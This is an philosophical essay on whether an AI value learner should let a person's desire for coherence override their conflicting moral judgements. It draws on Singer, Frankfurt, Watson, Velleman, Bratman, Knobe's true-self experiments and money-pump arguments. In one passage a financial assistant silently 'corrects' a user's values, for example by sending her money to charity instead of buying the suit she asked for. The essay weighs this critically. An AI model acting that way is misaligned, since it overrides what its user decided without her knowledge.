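# Should a value learner put people's desire for coherence above their particular judgements?

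## The problem of inconsistent judgements

People make many of their moral judgements one case at a time, and the judgements sometimes conflict. Many people also want their judgements to fit together. Both facts matter for a value learner, which is an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, statements or ratings and then acts on the result. When a person's judgements conflict, the system needs some way of deciding whether the person's wish for consistency can overrule one of them. A standard example has three parts:

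1. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
2. It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
3. Nothing morally important separates the two cases.

Each claim seems right to many people, but they cannot all be true. If the cases do not differ in any important way, the two acts are either both wrong or both permissible. But someone who accepts the first two claims condemns one act and permits the other.

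The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this version in an essay on why people who doubt that there is an objective moral truth should bother with moral philosophy. He makes the conflict exact by suggesting that the third claim could be worded as a conditional: if leaving the nearby child is wrong, then buying the suit is not permissible. He also turns the example into three plans: to blame people who leave nearby children to drown, not to blame people who buy suits, and to blame either both groups or neither. Nobody can carry out all three. The version with plans is useful because it works even for people who think moral claims are neither true nor false, since they still have to either blame the suit buyers or not.

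The child in the pond comes from an essay that the philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, when millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. Giving What We Can reprints it as *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. In Singer's version, the rescuer only gets muddy clothes. Singer wants readers to give up the second claim. He argues that distance makes no moral difference, and that it is wrong to buy clothes just to look well dressed when the money could keep someone from starving. He admits that most people judge differently. They feel no shame about buying new clothes or a new car, and giving the money away does not occur to them.

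In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) describes putting the case to his students. They agree unanimously that they would have to rescue the child, and virtually all agree that distance and nationality make no moral difference. When he points out that they could all save distant children at small cost, they raise practical doubts about corruption, wasted aid and population growth, but few challenge the ethics. Singer is reporting on his own classes, and he asks the questions in an order that leads towards his conclusion. Still, his account suggests that people readily accept the first and third claims together, and their purchases suggest that most also accept the second.

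A particular judgement is a verdict about a single case, such as that it is wrong to leave this child in this pond. A principle is a general claim that covers many cases, such as "distance makes no moral difference". Anyone who accepts that principle has a reason to accept the third claim. The desire for coherence is the desire that one's other desires and judgements fit together, and people have it to different degrees. Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares, who writes that "when I look upon myself and find inconsistencies, I care about resolving them". Carlsmith also describes people who, when told of an inconsistency in their ethics, reply that they don't care much about being consistent.

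### Why a learner meets the problem

Designers turn to value learning because they cannot write down everything that people care about. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives the example of a very capable system with the goal of curing cancer. That goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments, so the system has to learn from people what else matters. But Soares describes human preferences as "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory", so the conflicts are already present in what the system learns from.

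*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured a simple kind of inconsistency, in which people answer the same question differently when asked again. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, based on eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, including the same six cases, each shown twice. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated case changed about 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved harder trade-offs. This instability made people's judgements harder to learn. One type of model, trained separately on each person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

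Keswani and colleagues then ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier answer, their later one, some mixture, or neither when the two differ. They would like a learner to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, though they found that choices alone rarely show which is which. When someone gives different answers on Monday and Thursday, one of them may be a slip, and asking again may help. The three claims about the pond and the suit are harder in this respect, because a person can hold all three steadily for years, and asking again then only produces the same conflict.

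### Three things the learner can do

Suppose an AI assistant handles a woman's money. She has made all three claims to it at different times, and she has also told it that she wants to be consistent. Now she asks it to order a suit.

The assistant could change one of her judgements. It might conclude that she is really committed to helping the distant child and send the money to a charity, or conclude that distance matters to her after all and order the suit. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an essay on procedures for making preferences consistent, discusses this option. An assistant that learns the preferences of a less coherent person might "correct" the inconsistent ones, partly so that nobody can exploit the assistant through them. This has some merit, since she asked for consistency. But she didn't say which claim to drop, and the conflict could be resolved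 in several ways, with very different effects on her finances and on the child.

She also hasn't changed her mind; the assistant has only changed its record of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real use of AI language models can disempower people, counts a changed position as genuine moral learning when the user has reflected on the AI's perspective and feels that the new view represents their own values. This test concerns what a conversation does to a person, not a silent correction inside an assistant, but she can't reflect on a correction she never sees.

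The assistant could instead keep all three claims and act case by case. Carlsmith describes a human version of this policy, in which people do whatever seems intuitively reasonable in each situation and don't worry about the general pattern. The assistant would order the suit today and call for help tomorrow if a child fell into a pond nearby. That matches both of her particular judgements but not the third claim, because the assistant would treat the cases differently while still having on record that nothing important separates them. Her wish to be consistent would also have no effect on what the assistant did.

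The assistant could also point out the conflict before it orders the suit and let her decide. For people who seem to deliberate about each case in a complex way, Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest following their current preferences but showing them where their answers to the same case differ. By the standards of *Who's in Charge?*, an AI does not distort a user's judgement by helping them articulate values they already held but hadn't fully examined.

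Asking has its own difficulties. Soares points out that any question a system asks its operator will affect the operator in some way. Singer asks his students about the child in the pond first, so they are already convinced of a duty to rescue when he asks about the distant child. If the conversation started with whether people may spend their own wages on clothes, they might well reach a different conclusion. The woman may also be too busy to answer, or may say that she doesn't know. The assistant must still either order the suit or not, so it needs a default even if it always asks first.

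### Why the learner cannot stay neutral

A learner's output determines whether it can represent what a person values without taking a side. Many designs produce a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the system then acts to make that number as high as possible. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, most approaches to making AI systems act on human values assume that a utility function can represent a person's preferences.

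Let *c* be the value of saving a child and *s* the value of having the suit. The judgement about the pond requires *c* > *s*. The judgement about the purchase has no exact translation, because a system that maximises one number has no category for acts that are permissible but not the best. The nearest is that having the suit is at least as good as saving the distant child, so *s* ≥ *c*. If nothing important separates the cases, *c* is the same in both, and no pair of numbers satisfies both conditions.

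The function can still exist, but only if one of the claims is dropped. If the designer makes *c* larger for nearby children than for distant ones, the function fits both particular judgements but contradicts the claim that the cases are alike. If *c* is the same for all children, then buying the suit is a mistake when *c* is larger than *s*, and the system has no reason to prefer rescuing the child in the pond when it isn't. A learner that saw only the woman's conduct would probably end up giving less weight to distant children, because she rescues the nearby child but buys the suit, and nothing she does reveals her belief that distance doesn't matter. The learner would then override that belief without anyone having decided that it should.

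Conflicts like this also arise on a larger scale. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) draws on proofs by ethicists that appear to show that every formal definition of a good outcome for a population violates some strong moral intuition. He concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use objective functions in the strict sense, and he explores objectives that include uncertainty. These results concern whole populations, so they do not settle what to do about one person with three claims. An assistant that is uncertain about the woman's values must still decide whether to order the suit.

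A learner that copies a person's verdicts without producing a utility function has trouble with new cases. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had an occasion to show it. A learner can match every value a person has expressed and still have no information about the rest. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) gives a related reason why designers often prefer a learned reward function, which scores outcomes much as a utility function does, to a copy of someone's behaviour. The system may have to work in new environments or do better than people do.

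Suppose that, for the price of a suit, the assistant can operate a remote-controlled lifeboat that will pull a drowning child out of a lake on another continent. The woman has never considered this case. De Font-Reaulx thinks a learner can fill such gaps by inferring some values from others. For instance, it can infer that someone who values their health will not want the scorpion. But when a person's values are inconsistent, the inferences conflict. If the assistant starts from the woman's view that distance makes no difference, it will predict that she wants to pay for the lifeboat. If it starts from her willingness to buy the suit, it will predict that she thinks it is permissible to decline.

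Carlsmith replies on behalf of people who decide case by case that they usually have intuitions about a new situation, and that when they don't, they can work out what to do then. This is a reasonable reply for a person, who can consult those intuitions in each new case. A value learner has only a record of a person's past verdicts. It must either ask the person or extend the record by some general pattern, and any pattern it chooses will favour some of the person's claims over others.

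Copying also preserves whatever is wrong with the verdicts. Carlsmith notes that going with one's gut in each case "looks like the type of thing slaveholders could have said". Slaveholders approved of slavery case by case, and a learner that faithfully copied their judgements would approve of it too. Carlsmith adds that people who reject moral truth still have to explain what makes the slaveholder's policy wrong. But the worry about learners doesn't depend on that explanation, because some people hold prejudices that they would themselves reject if they noticed the conflict with their other beliefs, and a learner that copies their verdicts preserves those prejudices too.

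### Two risks

A learner that makes people's values more coherent may remove something they care about. Carlsmith stresses that conflicting preferences are still real preferences, and that some part of the person cared about each of them. He gives the example of someone who intends always to give everyone equal consideration and also to be especially helpful to friends. Nobody can do both, on any reasonable reading. A learner that kept only the more general commitment would make the person's values more consistent, but it would remove the special help for friends, which may be one of the things they would least like to lose.

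A learner that leaves people's judgements alone may lock in errors they would have been glad to correct. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that systems trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. Suppose the woman neglects distant children only because she never sees them, and would be sorry to find this out. An assistant that treats her neglect as a value will continue to neglect them, and nothing in its results will prompt her to reconsider.

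The same behaviour can raise both risks. *consistencies as meta preferences*, an essay on how to tell consistent preferences from inconsistent ones, considers someone who wants a certain average amount of social contact each week, and so might seek company on some days and avoid it on others. A learner could treat this as an error and reduce it to wanting company, wanting to avoid company, or nothing at all, but if it finds errors everywhere, it will leave the person with no preferences. It could accept the weekly average as a genuine preference, but if it accepts everything, it will turn each mood swing and minor bias into a value. Or it could treat company as a means to something else, such as feeling connected, which television or a drug might also supply, but if it always looks for something deeper, it will reduce the person's life to a few simple variables. The behaviour is the same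 in each case, so watching it more closely will not show which treatment is right. The essay suggests looking at what people want their own preferences to be.

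## Second-order desires and endorsement

A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Writers on AI alignment call it a meta-preference. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such desires in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). *Free Will* (Watson 1982) reprints that essay beside Watson's reply, "Free Agency" (1975). Frankfurt wanted to explain what makes someone a person and what it means for a will to be free. His account also suggests a rule that a value learner could easily adopt for serving a person whose desires conflict, though he was not giving advice on that problem.

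### Three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or to refrain from it, such as a desire to take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug himself so he can understand his patients better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and may even arrange things so that he can't.

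Most second-order desires go further than the doctor's. A man who wants to want to concentrate on his work usually also hopes that this desire will outweigh his other desires and lead him to work. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that someone acts on, and "second-order volition" to mean wanting a certain desire to be one's will. He thinks having such volitions is what makes someone a person.

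Frankfurt illustrates the idea with addicts who all have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. He fights the craving and always loses. Frankfurt grants that both desires are literally the addict's, but says that the addict identifies with the desire to refrain, makes it "more truly his own", and withdraws from the craving. The addict can therefore say that he takes the drug against his will.

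The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Although he can reason very well about how to get the drug, he never asks whether he wants to want it. Frankfurt counts all animals and very young children as wantons. He doesn't call any wanton a person, but he admits that this use of the word is somewhat arbitrary.

Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt still denies that this man has free will, even though he takes the drug freely. The philosopher Scanlon explains that the man's approval merely happens to match a craving that would have moved him anyway.

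### From endorsement to a rule

Suppose the unwilling addict has an AI assistant. In the morning he tells it that he wishes he could stop wanting the drug, and at midnight he asks it to find him some. A learner that looked only at how often and how hard he pursues the drug would conclude that he values it above almost everything else. Frankfurt's account supports a more sensible answer, and someone might extend it to the desire for coherence like this:

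1. When a person's desires or judgements conflict, their second-order desires settle which ones are truly their own.
2. A learner should act on the ones that are truly the person's own.
3. The desire for coherence is a second-order desire.
4. So the desire for coherence settles which of the person's judgements a learner should act on.

Frankfurt's willing addict is a problem for the idea that a learner should simply act on whichever desires are the person's own. The addict endorses his craving, so under this rule, his assistant should help him keep it and revive it if it fades. Some people would accept this out of respect for an adult's choices. But they could not defend it by saying that his endorsement shows good judgement, because Frankfurt doesn't require any. He says that a person may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming second-order volitions.

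Endorsement can also have a bad source, such as conditioning. Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to like their assigned lives, might have fully functioning second-order volitions, and it seems that they might. This matters for an assistant that talks to people every day, because it may have helped produce the endorsement it then treats as decisive.

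The rule also needs to cover desires that the person rejects. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) argues that a desire doesn't automatically give someone a reason to satisfy it. "What it gives him is a problem", which is whether to accept the desire or disown it. Frankfurt imagines having a sudden urge, out of nowhere, to kill his beloved son. He argues that the urge would give him no reason at all to do it, and that it would be absurd to say he had a weak reason outweighed by stronger ones. A learner that followed this view would give a disowned desire zero weight.

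Zero is clearly right for the murderous urge, but less clearly right for a lasting desire that someone finds embarrassing or painful. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes an objection by the philosopher David Velleman based on Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred. Velleman thinks the patient became ill because he tried to cut himself off from one of his emotions, which is close to what Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt replied that repression pushes a desire out of consciousness, while a person can disown a desire and remain fully aware of it. That answers the comparison with repression, but the hatred was still the patient's own, whether he accepted it or not. People can also disown the better of two motives, as Huckleberry Finn does when he helps a friend escape from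 slavery and believes he is doing wrong.

A learner would also have trouble finding out which desires people disown. Frankfurt thinks people normally accept their own desires, and do so so easily that they seldom notice it. This gives a learner some reason to assume that people accept a desire until there are signs that they reject it. But he also thinks people can push desires away without being aware of it, so asking them won't always reveal what they have rejected.

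### Another desire in the queue

Watson argues that second-order desires don't settle conflicts between desires. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire, and being second-order gives it no authority over the others.

The woman from the earlier example, who asks her assistant to order a suit, could have this problem. She might want to care less about clothes and also want to feel less guilty about spending her own money. These second-order desires conflict. If she doesn't care which of them wins, she is like the wanton addict, only one level up. If she needs a third-order desire to settle the conflict, the same question arises about that desire, and then about a fourth-order one.

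Frankfurt had already seen the danger of a regress in 1971. He replied that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson objects to this reply on either of two readings. If it means only that the person refuses to go any higher, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment is what matters, people could commit themselves directly to a course of action, and second-order desires would have no special role.

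Frankfurt tried again in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987). According to Peeters, he admitted that his earlier language was "terribly obscure" and offered a comparison with arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the sum, then check the check, and so on without end. Stopping isn't arbitrary once the results agree and there is no reason to expect a different answer. Frankfurt argued that people can likewise stop evaluating their desires when they no longer find any conflict or doubt.

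The comparison shows that a person can have a good reason to stop checking. But repeating a sum is a good check because there is a correct total, and two careful additions are unlikely to miss it in the same way. It's not obvious that there is anything like a correct total when someone examines their own desires. A person might stop having doubts because they have thought well, because they are tired, or because they were conditioned from childhood not to doubt, as people are in *Brave New World*.

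In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt no longer required a person to do anything to identify with a desire. The person only had to be satisfied with it, meaning that they had no tendency to change their condition. Satisfaction needs no further act of approval, so the regress never starts. Rostbøll, in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, accepts that this may solve the regress but thinks Frankfurt's work contains several conceptions of freedom that can't be reconciled. Velleman objects, as Peeters also reports, that depression can produce the same absence of resistance. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, objects to basing identification on people's attitudes to their desires at all.

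Even if satisfaction stops the regress, it doesn't help the woman's assistant. If her three claims bother her, she isn't satisfied with them as a set, and Frankfurt's later account doesn't determine which one to drop. If they don't bother her, she is satisfied with an inconsistent set of judgements, and the account gives the assistant no reason to interfere.

### Valuing and desiring

Watson thinks the important difference is between desiring something and valuing it. He describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees anything good in what they desire. Watson also contrasts two people who give up sex. One thinks that sex is worth something but celibacy is worth more, so he sees his choice as involving a loss. The other thinks his sexual desires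 are the work of the devil, so he sees no loss.

A person's valuational system, in Watson's terms, is the set of considerations that, together with their factual beliefs, produces their judgements about what is best to do. Their motivational system is whatever moves them to act. People act freely when the two agree. For Watson, people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which desires they would like to have. Someone who decides that she ought to give money away will then want her generous desires to move her to act. This second-order volition comes from her judgement about giving, so the judgement doesn't need the volition's support.

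This avoids the regress, because values aren't just higher-order desires. Watson adds that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others they still hold. If they stepped back from all of their values at once, they would have no standpoint from which to judge.

A learner that followed Watson would look for the principles and aims that a person would defend in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", but it would have trouble recognising them. Watson concedes that behaviour alone won't easily separate values from desires, since people pursue both what they value and what they merely want. Moral language isn't a reliable sign either. Someone raised to believe that divorce is wicked may still call it wicked, and feel guilty about wanting a divorce, even though they no longer see any reason to stay married. The philosopher David Lewis, whom MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt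 II* discusses, proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. That would give a learner a definition to work with, but it would also bring back the second-order desires that Watson wanted to do without.

Both accounts are also difficult to apply to the woman and her suit. Frankfurt and Watson build their cases around a conflict between an urge and something more considered, whereas her three claims are all judgements. She may also crave new clothes, but her view that it is permissible to buy the suit isn't a craving, and she would probably defend it in a cool moment. All three claims therefore belong to what Watson calls her valuational system. He accepts that such a system can contain conflicts that the person cannot resolve, and distinguishing valuing from desiring doesn't help resolve them.

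### A second-order desire that names nothing

The desire for coherence is less specific than the unwilling addict's second-order volition. The addict wants to be rid of his craving for the drug, so if his assistant could change one of his desires, it would know which one to change. The woman wants her judgements to fit together, and her assistant could satisfy that wish by changing any of them.

She can keep or drop each of the three claims, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Only keeping all three is inconsistent, so her desire for coherence rules out one combination and leaves seven, including three that drop just a single claim. The addict's case is different because he has two conflicting desires and a volition about which one should win.

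The desire for coherence doesn't fit Frankfurt's definition of a second-order desire very well. He says someone has one when they want to have "a certain desire" or want a certain desire to be their will. The woman has no particular desire or judgement in mind. She could very much want to be consistent without having a view about which of the three claims to give up, and then she would have no second-order volition about any of them. She would be in the wanton's position with respect to these claims, except that the conflict would trouble her.

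The argument for the rule fails here because the desire for coherence isn't about any particular judgement. Even if second-order desires about particular judgements settle which of those judgements are a person's own, the desire for coherence can't. If an assistant drops the second claim and sends her money to a charity, it can't claim that she wanted this just because she wanted to be consistent.

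Her desire still gives the assistant a reason to point out the conflict and to look for more specific second-order desires. If she has said she wishes she cared more about people far away, that wish does favour one side, much as the addict's does. Her desire for coherence may also come with conditions. She might want to be consistent only if it doesn't mean giving up something she cares about more. That is one reason to give such a desire a weight in the overall decision rather than a veto, as the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong does with meta-preferences.

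### Making sense to oneself

The strongest case for giving the desire for coherence special standing rests on the idea that nobody could act without some desire of this kind, not on its being second-order. Velleman has defended a view like this for decades. His first book on the subject argued that the desire for self-knowledge is the central motive in all human behaviour. *Practical Reflection* (1992), a review of the book, explains that people can get true beliefs either by fitting their beliefs to the facts or by changing the facts to fit their beliefs. Velleman thinks that people come to know themselves mainly in the second way. For example, someone who expects to go for a walk, and then goes, has made her belief about herself true.

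Velleman (2014), in *Responses to Critics*, illustrates the later version of the view with a person who starts crying uncontrollably. At first the crying just happens. Then the person realises what there is to cry about, sees that crying makes sense, and settles down to have a good cry. Grief is still the main motive, but a drive towards self-understanding now supports it. If the person had found nothing to cry about, the same drive would have worked against the crying, which would have tapered off. Velleman argues that this drive turns mere behaviour into action, and that without it people would not choose between alternatives or act for reasons.

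If Velleman is right, the desire to make sense to oneself differs from the other competing desires Watson describes, because a person could not lose it and still be an agent. They could lose the desire for a suit, or even the desire to help distant children, and remain one. Velleman concludes that intelligibility is a standard for every action, as truth is for every belief.

The philosopher Philip Clark objects that an agent might need only a separate aim for each action, such as making sense while cooking shrimp Alfredo, and no general aim that all agents share. Velleman answers that someone still choosing between two actions is already trying to do whichever makes more sense. An aim tied to one of the actions couldn't guide that choice. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show that the shared aim is to have consistent moral judgements.

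A person can make sense to herself without being consistent. Velleman describes a passage of philosophical writing whose thoughts follow a psychological order rather than a logical one, and he thinks its author still made sense to himself. The same can be true of the woman. She buys suits, as her colleagues do, and she would jump into a pond to save a child because she would be able to see the child drowning. She can understand all of this without having consistent views about distance. A person might even make more sense by becoming worse. For example, a miser who is occasionally generous would be easier to understand if he stopped being generous.

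Velleman supports his view with experiments in which psychologists induced people to say or choose something, and the people then came to believe what they had said or to want what they had chosen. He takes this as evidence of a strong and largely unconscious drive to make attitudes and behaviour consistent. But the participants became consistent by changing their attitudes to fit whatever the experimenters had got them to do. Such a drive may be essential to agency and still be a poor guide to which judgement someone ought to keep.

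Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, bases his argument for coherence on the role of plans. Metapsychology's review of his book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* explains that people can desire two incompatible things but can't rationally intend to get both. Plans must meet this stricter standard because people rely on them to organise their lives over time and to coordinate with others. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman says that these practical benefits don't fully explain why someone should be consistent in a particular case, and adds that consistency is one of the conditions for governing oneself. If the woman plans to spend the same £500 on both the suit and a donation, her plans don't form a single position that she can act from.

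Bratman's argument gives the assistant a clear reason to speak up about the £500, but less reason to correct her three claims. She can buy suits and rescue nearby children for the rest of her life without her plans conflicting. They would conflict only if she also planned to treat the two cases alike, as in Carlsmith's version of the example with plans to blame people. One could also doubt that self-governance requires consistency every time, since a person who governs her life well overall can surely have a few conflicting plans. Bratman himself claims in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* that there is "normally" a reason of this kind to be consistent in the particular case.

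*Normativity and self-relations* (2014) criticises both Velleman and Bratman and points out that each thinks coherence matters because a relation people have to themselves requires it. For Velleman that relation is self-understanding, and for Bratman it is self-governance. If they are right, coherence has authority only where understanding or governing oneself depends on it. Neither argument determines which claim the woman should give up. Whether a desire for coherence should outrank other wants is a separate dispute.

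### Which side people call the real self

Much of the appeal of Frankfurt's account comes from most readers' sense that the unwilling addict's craving isn't part of who he really is. Frankfurt's explanation is that the addict himself rejects the craving. In "Value Judgments and the True Self" (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested a different explanation, that people see the true self in whatever they themselves think is good.

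In their first study, participants read about people who had changed morally, some for the better and some for the worse, and judged whether the change reflected the person's true self. They saw the true self in the good changes more than in the bad ones. Lee and Feldman, at the University of Hong Kong, repeated the study in 2025 with about 800 participants and found the same pattern, but a smaller effect. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a database of replications, gives the effect sizes as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that the type of change explains once other factors are set aside. It was 0.39 in the original (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.51) and 0.20 in the replication (0.16 to 0.23).

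Participants in the replication also rated how far each change reflected the person's "surface self". *Reply to decision letter #372*, the response to the replication's reviewers, reports average ratings of 47.4 for good changes and 47.6 for bad ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. So participants credited good changes to the true self, but they didn't treat bad changes as any more superficial than good ones. This finding supports a weaker claim than the view that a bad craving is an outside force acting against the real person.

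People disagree about what is good, and their views of the true self differ accordingly. Autostraddle's *Philosopher Unsure If The True Self Is Gay*, a press account of Knobe's research, describes an item about Ralph, who stops putting financial success first and takes a low-paid job that benefits others. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that something deep within Ralph had always been calling him to do this. Liberals and conservatives each tended to find the true self in changes their own side approves of, such as renouncing homosexuality in the case of conservatives.

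Knobe's best-known example is Mark Pierpont, an evangelical Christian who believed that homosexuality was wrong and was attracted to men. On Frankfurt's account, Pierpont's rejection of the attraction should settle which side is his real self. But in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), Knobe says that people will judge Pierpont's real self differently depending on whether they think a gay life is valuable. Newman, Bloom and Knobe tested conflicts like his in their third study and found that people took the side they thought good to be the real self, whether it was a belief or a feeling. The writer Noah Millman, whom The Dish also quotes, suggests that for Pierpont himself the real self was "the one in conflict", because the desires and the repression both came from him.

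Knobe's *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024) separates the two explanations by reversing the addict's case. Sandra feels a strong aversion to heroin, but her friends all use it, and she wishes she could lose the aversion and fit in. Her second-order desire now favours the drug. If rejecting a desire were enough to make it alien, people would see her aversion as alien, but they tend not to. A value learner that always sided with the second-order desire would help Sandra start using heroin.

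Almost everyone already has a view about heroin, so Knobe adds a case with nothing obviously good or bad on either side. Sandra is now a student who feels drawn to one subject and stays up at night reading about it, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she should study another. Knobe says most people locate her true self in the urge, not in the reflective judgement. His post gives no figures for this case, so it is weaker evidence than the replicated study, but it tests Frankfurt's idea more directly, and the result counts against it.

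A defender of Frankfurt can fairly say that these experiments show only what people believe about the true self, and that most people could be wrong. But the main evidence that the higher level is authentic was people's reaction to the addict's case, and the experiments explain that reaction without giving the higher level any special role. They also point to a practical problem for anyone who builds a value learner. If designers or human raters decide which of a user's conflicting judgements is authentic, they will probably choose the one they agree with. A rater who accepts Singer's argument will think that the woman really wants to help the distant child, and a rater who doesn't will think that she really wants the suit.

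## Kinds of consistency and the argument from money pumps

The woman who wants her assistant to order a suit has said she wants to be consistent, but she could mean at least four things. She may want to stop believing claims that can't all be true, to treat similar cases alike, to have preferences that obey certain formal rules, or to bring her judgements under a few simple principles. The arguments for these demands differ a lot in strength, so an assistant that treats them as the same will probably correct her too much or too little.

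### Four demands

Literal inconsistency means holding claims that can't all be true, or plans that nobody can carry out together. Carlsmith gives the simplest case, a person who has decided both to buy a suit and not to buy it. He says this policy "just isn't a thing". The person will either buy the suit or not, however much they want to do both. People who say they don't care about consistency sometimes seem to think that not caring will let them have everything, but Carlsmith answers that it won't.

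His point is about what people do. The woman can believe three conflicting claims for decades, and her assistant can keep all three on record, but neither can act on all three.

Treating like cases alike means judging two cases differently only when they differ in a way that matters. A teacher who fails one student for handing in an essay a day late, and passes another who did the same, seems to break this rule. But the two marks don't contradict each other. The teacher is literally inconsistent only if the teacher also claims that the students don't differ in any way that matters. The woman has made this kind of claim about the pond and the suit. If she withdrew it, she could consistently keep her other two judgements.

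Structural requirements apply to the pattern of someone's preferences. The best known is transitivity, which requires anyone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, to like A at least as much as C. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends this and related rules in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where he illustrates a violation with cups of coffee. A drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Preferences that form a loop like this are called cyclic.

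Independence is a structural requirement on preferences between gambles. If someone prefers one option to another, adding the same chance of some third outcome to both shouldn't reverse the preference. Suppose a man prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, because he doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But he prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since he might get nothing either way. The second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each, so his preferences violate independence.

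People can carry out policies that break these rules. The coffee drinker can always choose between two cups, and if someone offers her all three, she will take one somehow. Carlsmith makes the same point with a much higher-stakes example from population ethics. World A contains a few people with wonderful lives. In world A+, their lives are even better, and there are also a huge number of lizards far away whose lives are barely worth living. In world Z, the people and the lizards all have the same life, slightly better than the lizards' life in A+. If A+ has 100 people at a welfare level of 100 and a million lizards at level 1, its total welfare is 1,010,000. Putting everyone at level 2 in Z raises the total to 2,000,200 and makes them all equal.

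Many people prefer A+ to A, because it helps everyone who already exists and harms nobody. They can see why Z is better than A+. They also think Z, a giant lizard farm, is much worse than A. These preferences violate transitivity, but a person who holds them could still choose between any two of the worlds.

Simplicity, or unity under a few principles, is a further demand. Carlsmith compares moral philosophy to drawing a curve through data points, where the points are intuitions about cases and the curve is a principle. A person could satisfy every demand so far and still need hundreds of separate principles to describe their judgements. In science, a curve with that many bends would probably predict new data badly. Carlsmith asks why anyone who doubts that there is a moral truth should prefer simpler curves in ethics, where on their view the curve has nothing to predict. He also asks whether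 slaveholders' values were bad because they took too long to describe. That clearly wasn't the reason, since a very cruel code can be short.

### Which differences count

A learner can't tell whether someone has broken a structural requirement until it knows what the person is choosing between. In one popular argument for transitivity, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and therefore wastes a lot of money on taxis. Stuart Armstrong replies that the taxis make sense if this person lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. The person wants to be in certain cities at certain times, and those preferences don't form a cycle.

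A learner that saw only the taxi receipts could interpret them as an error, a real preference or a means to something else, just as it could with the weekly average of social contact. If it treated the travelling as an error and kept the person in one city, they would lose their home or their job.

Armstrong argues that a demand for consistency can't settle which reading is right, because adding a time or a circumstance to the description will make almost any pattern consistent. On his view, people first consult their second-order desires to work out which of their preferences are the true ones, and only then can they call the others inconsistent. For example, someone's favourite film may change with their mood, and they may want more control over their moods without wanting a single favourite film. Armstrong adds that researchers who study inconsistent choices like to use money because any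 £1 is supposed to be as good as any other. But a coin collector may disagree, so even these studies assume something about which differences people care about.

This is a strong argument against a learner that looks only at behaviour, but it may also prove too much. Mamou (2018) explains why in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, using two well-known cases. In one, from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one. The choices look cyclic unless the description of the options includes taking the bigger apple from one's host.

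In the other case, from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is visiting Rome. If staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering count as different options, his preferences form a consistent ranking, with the first at the top and the second at the bottom.

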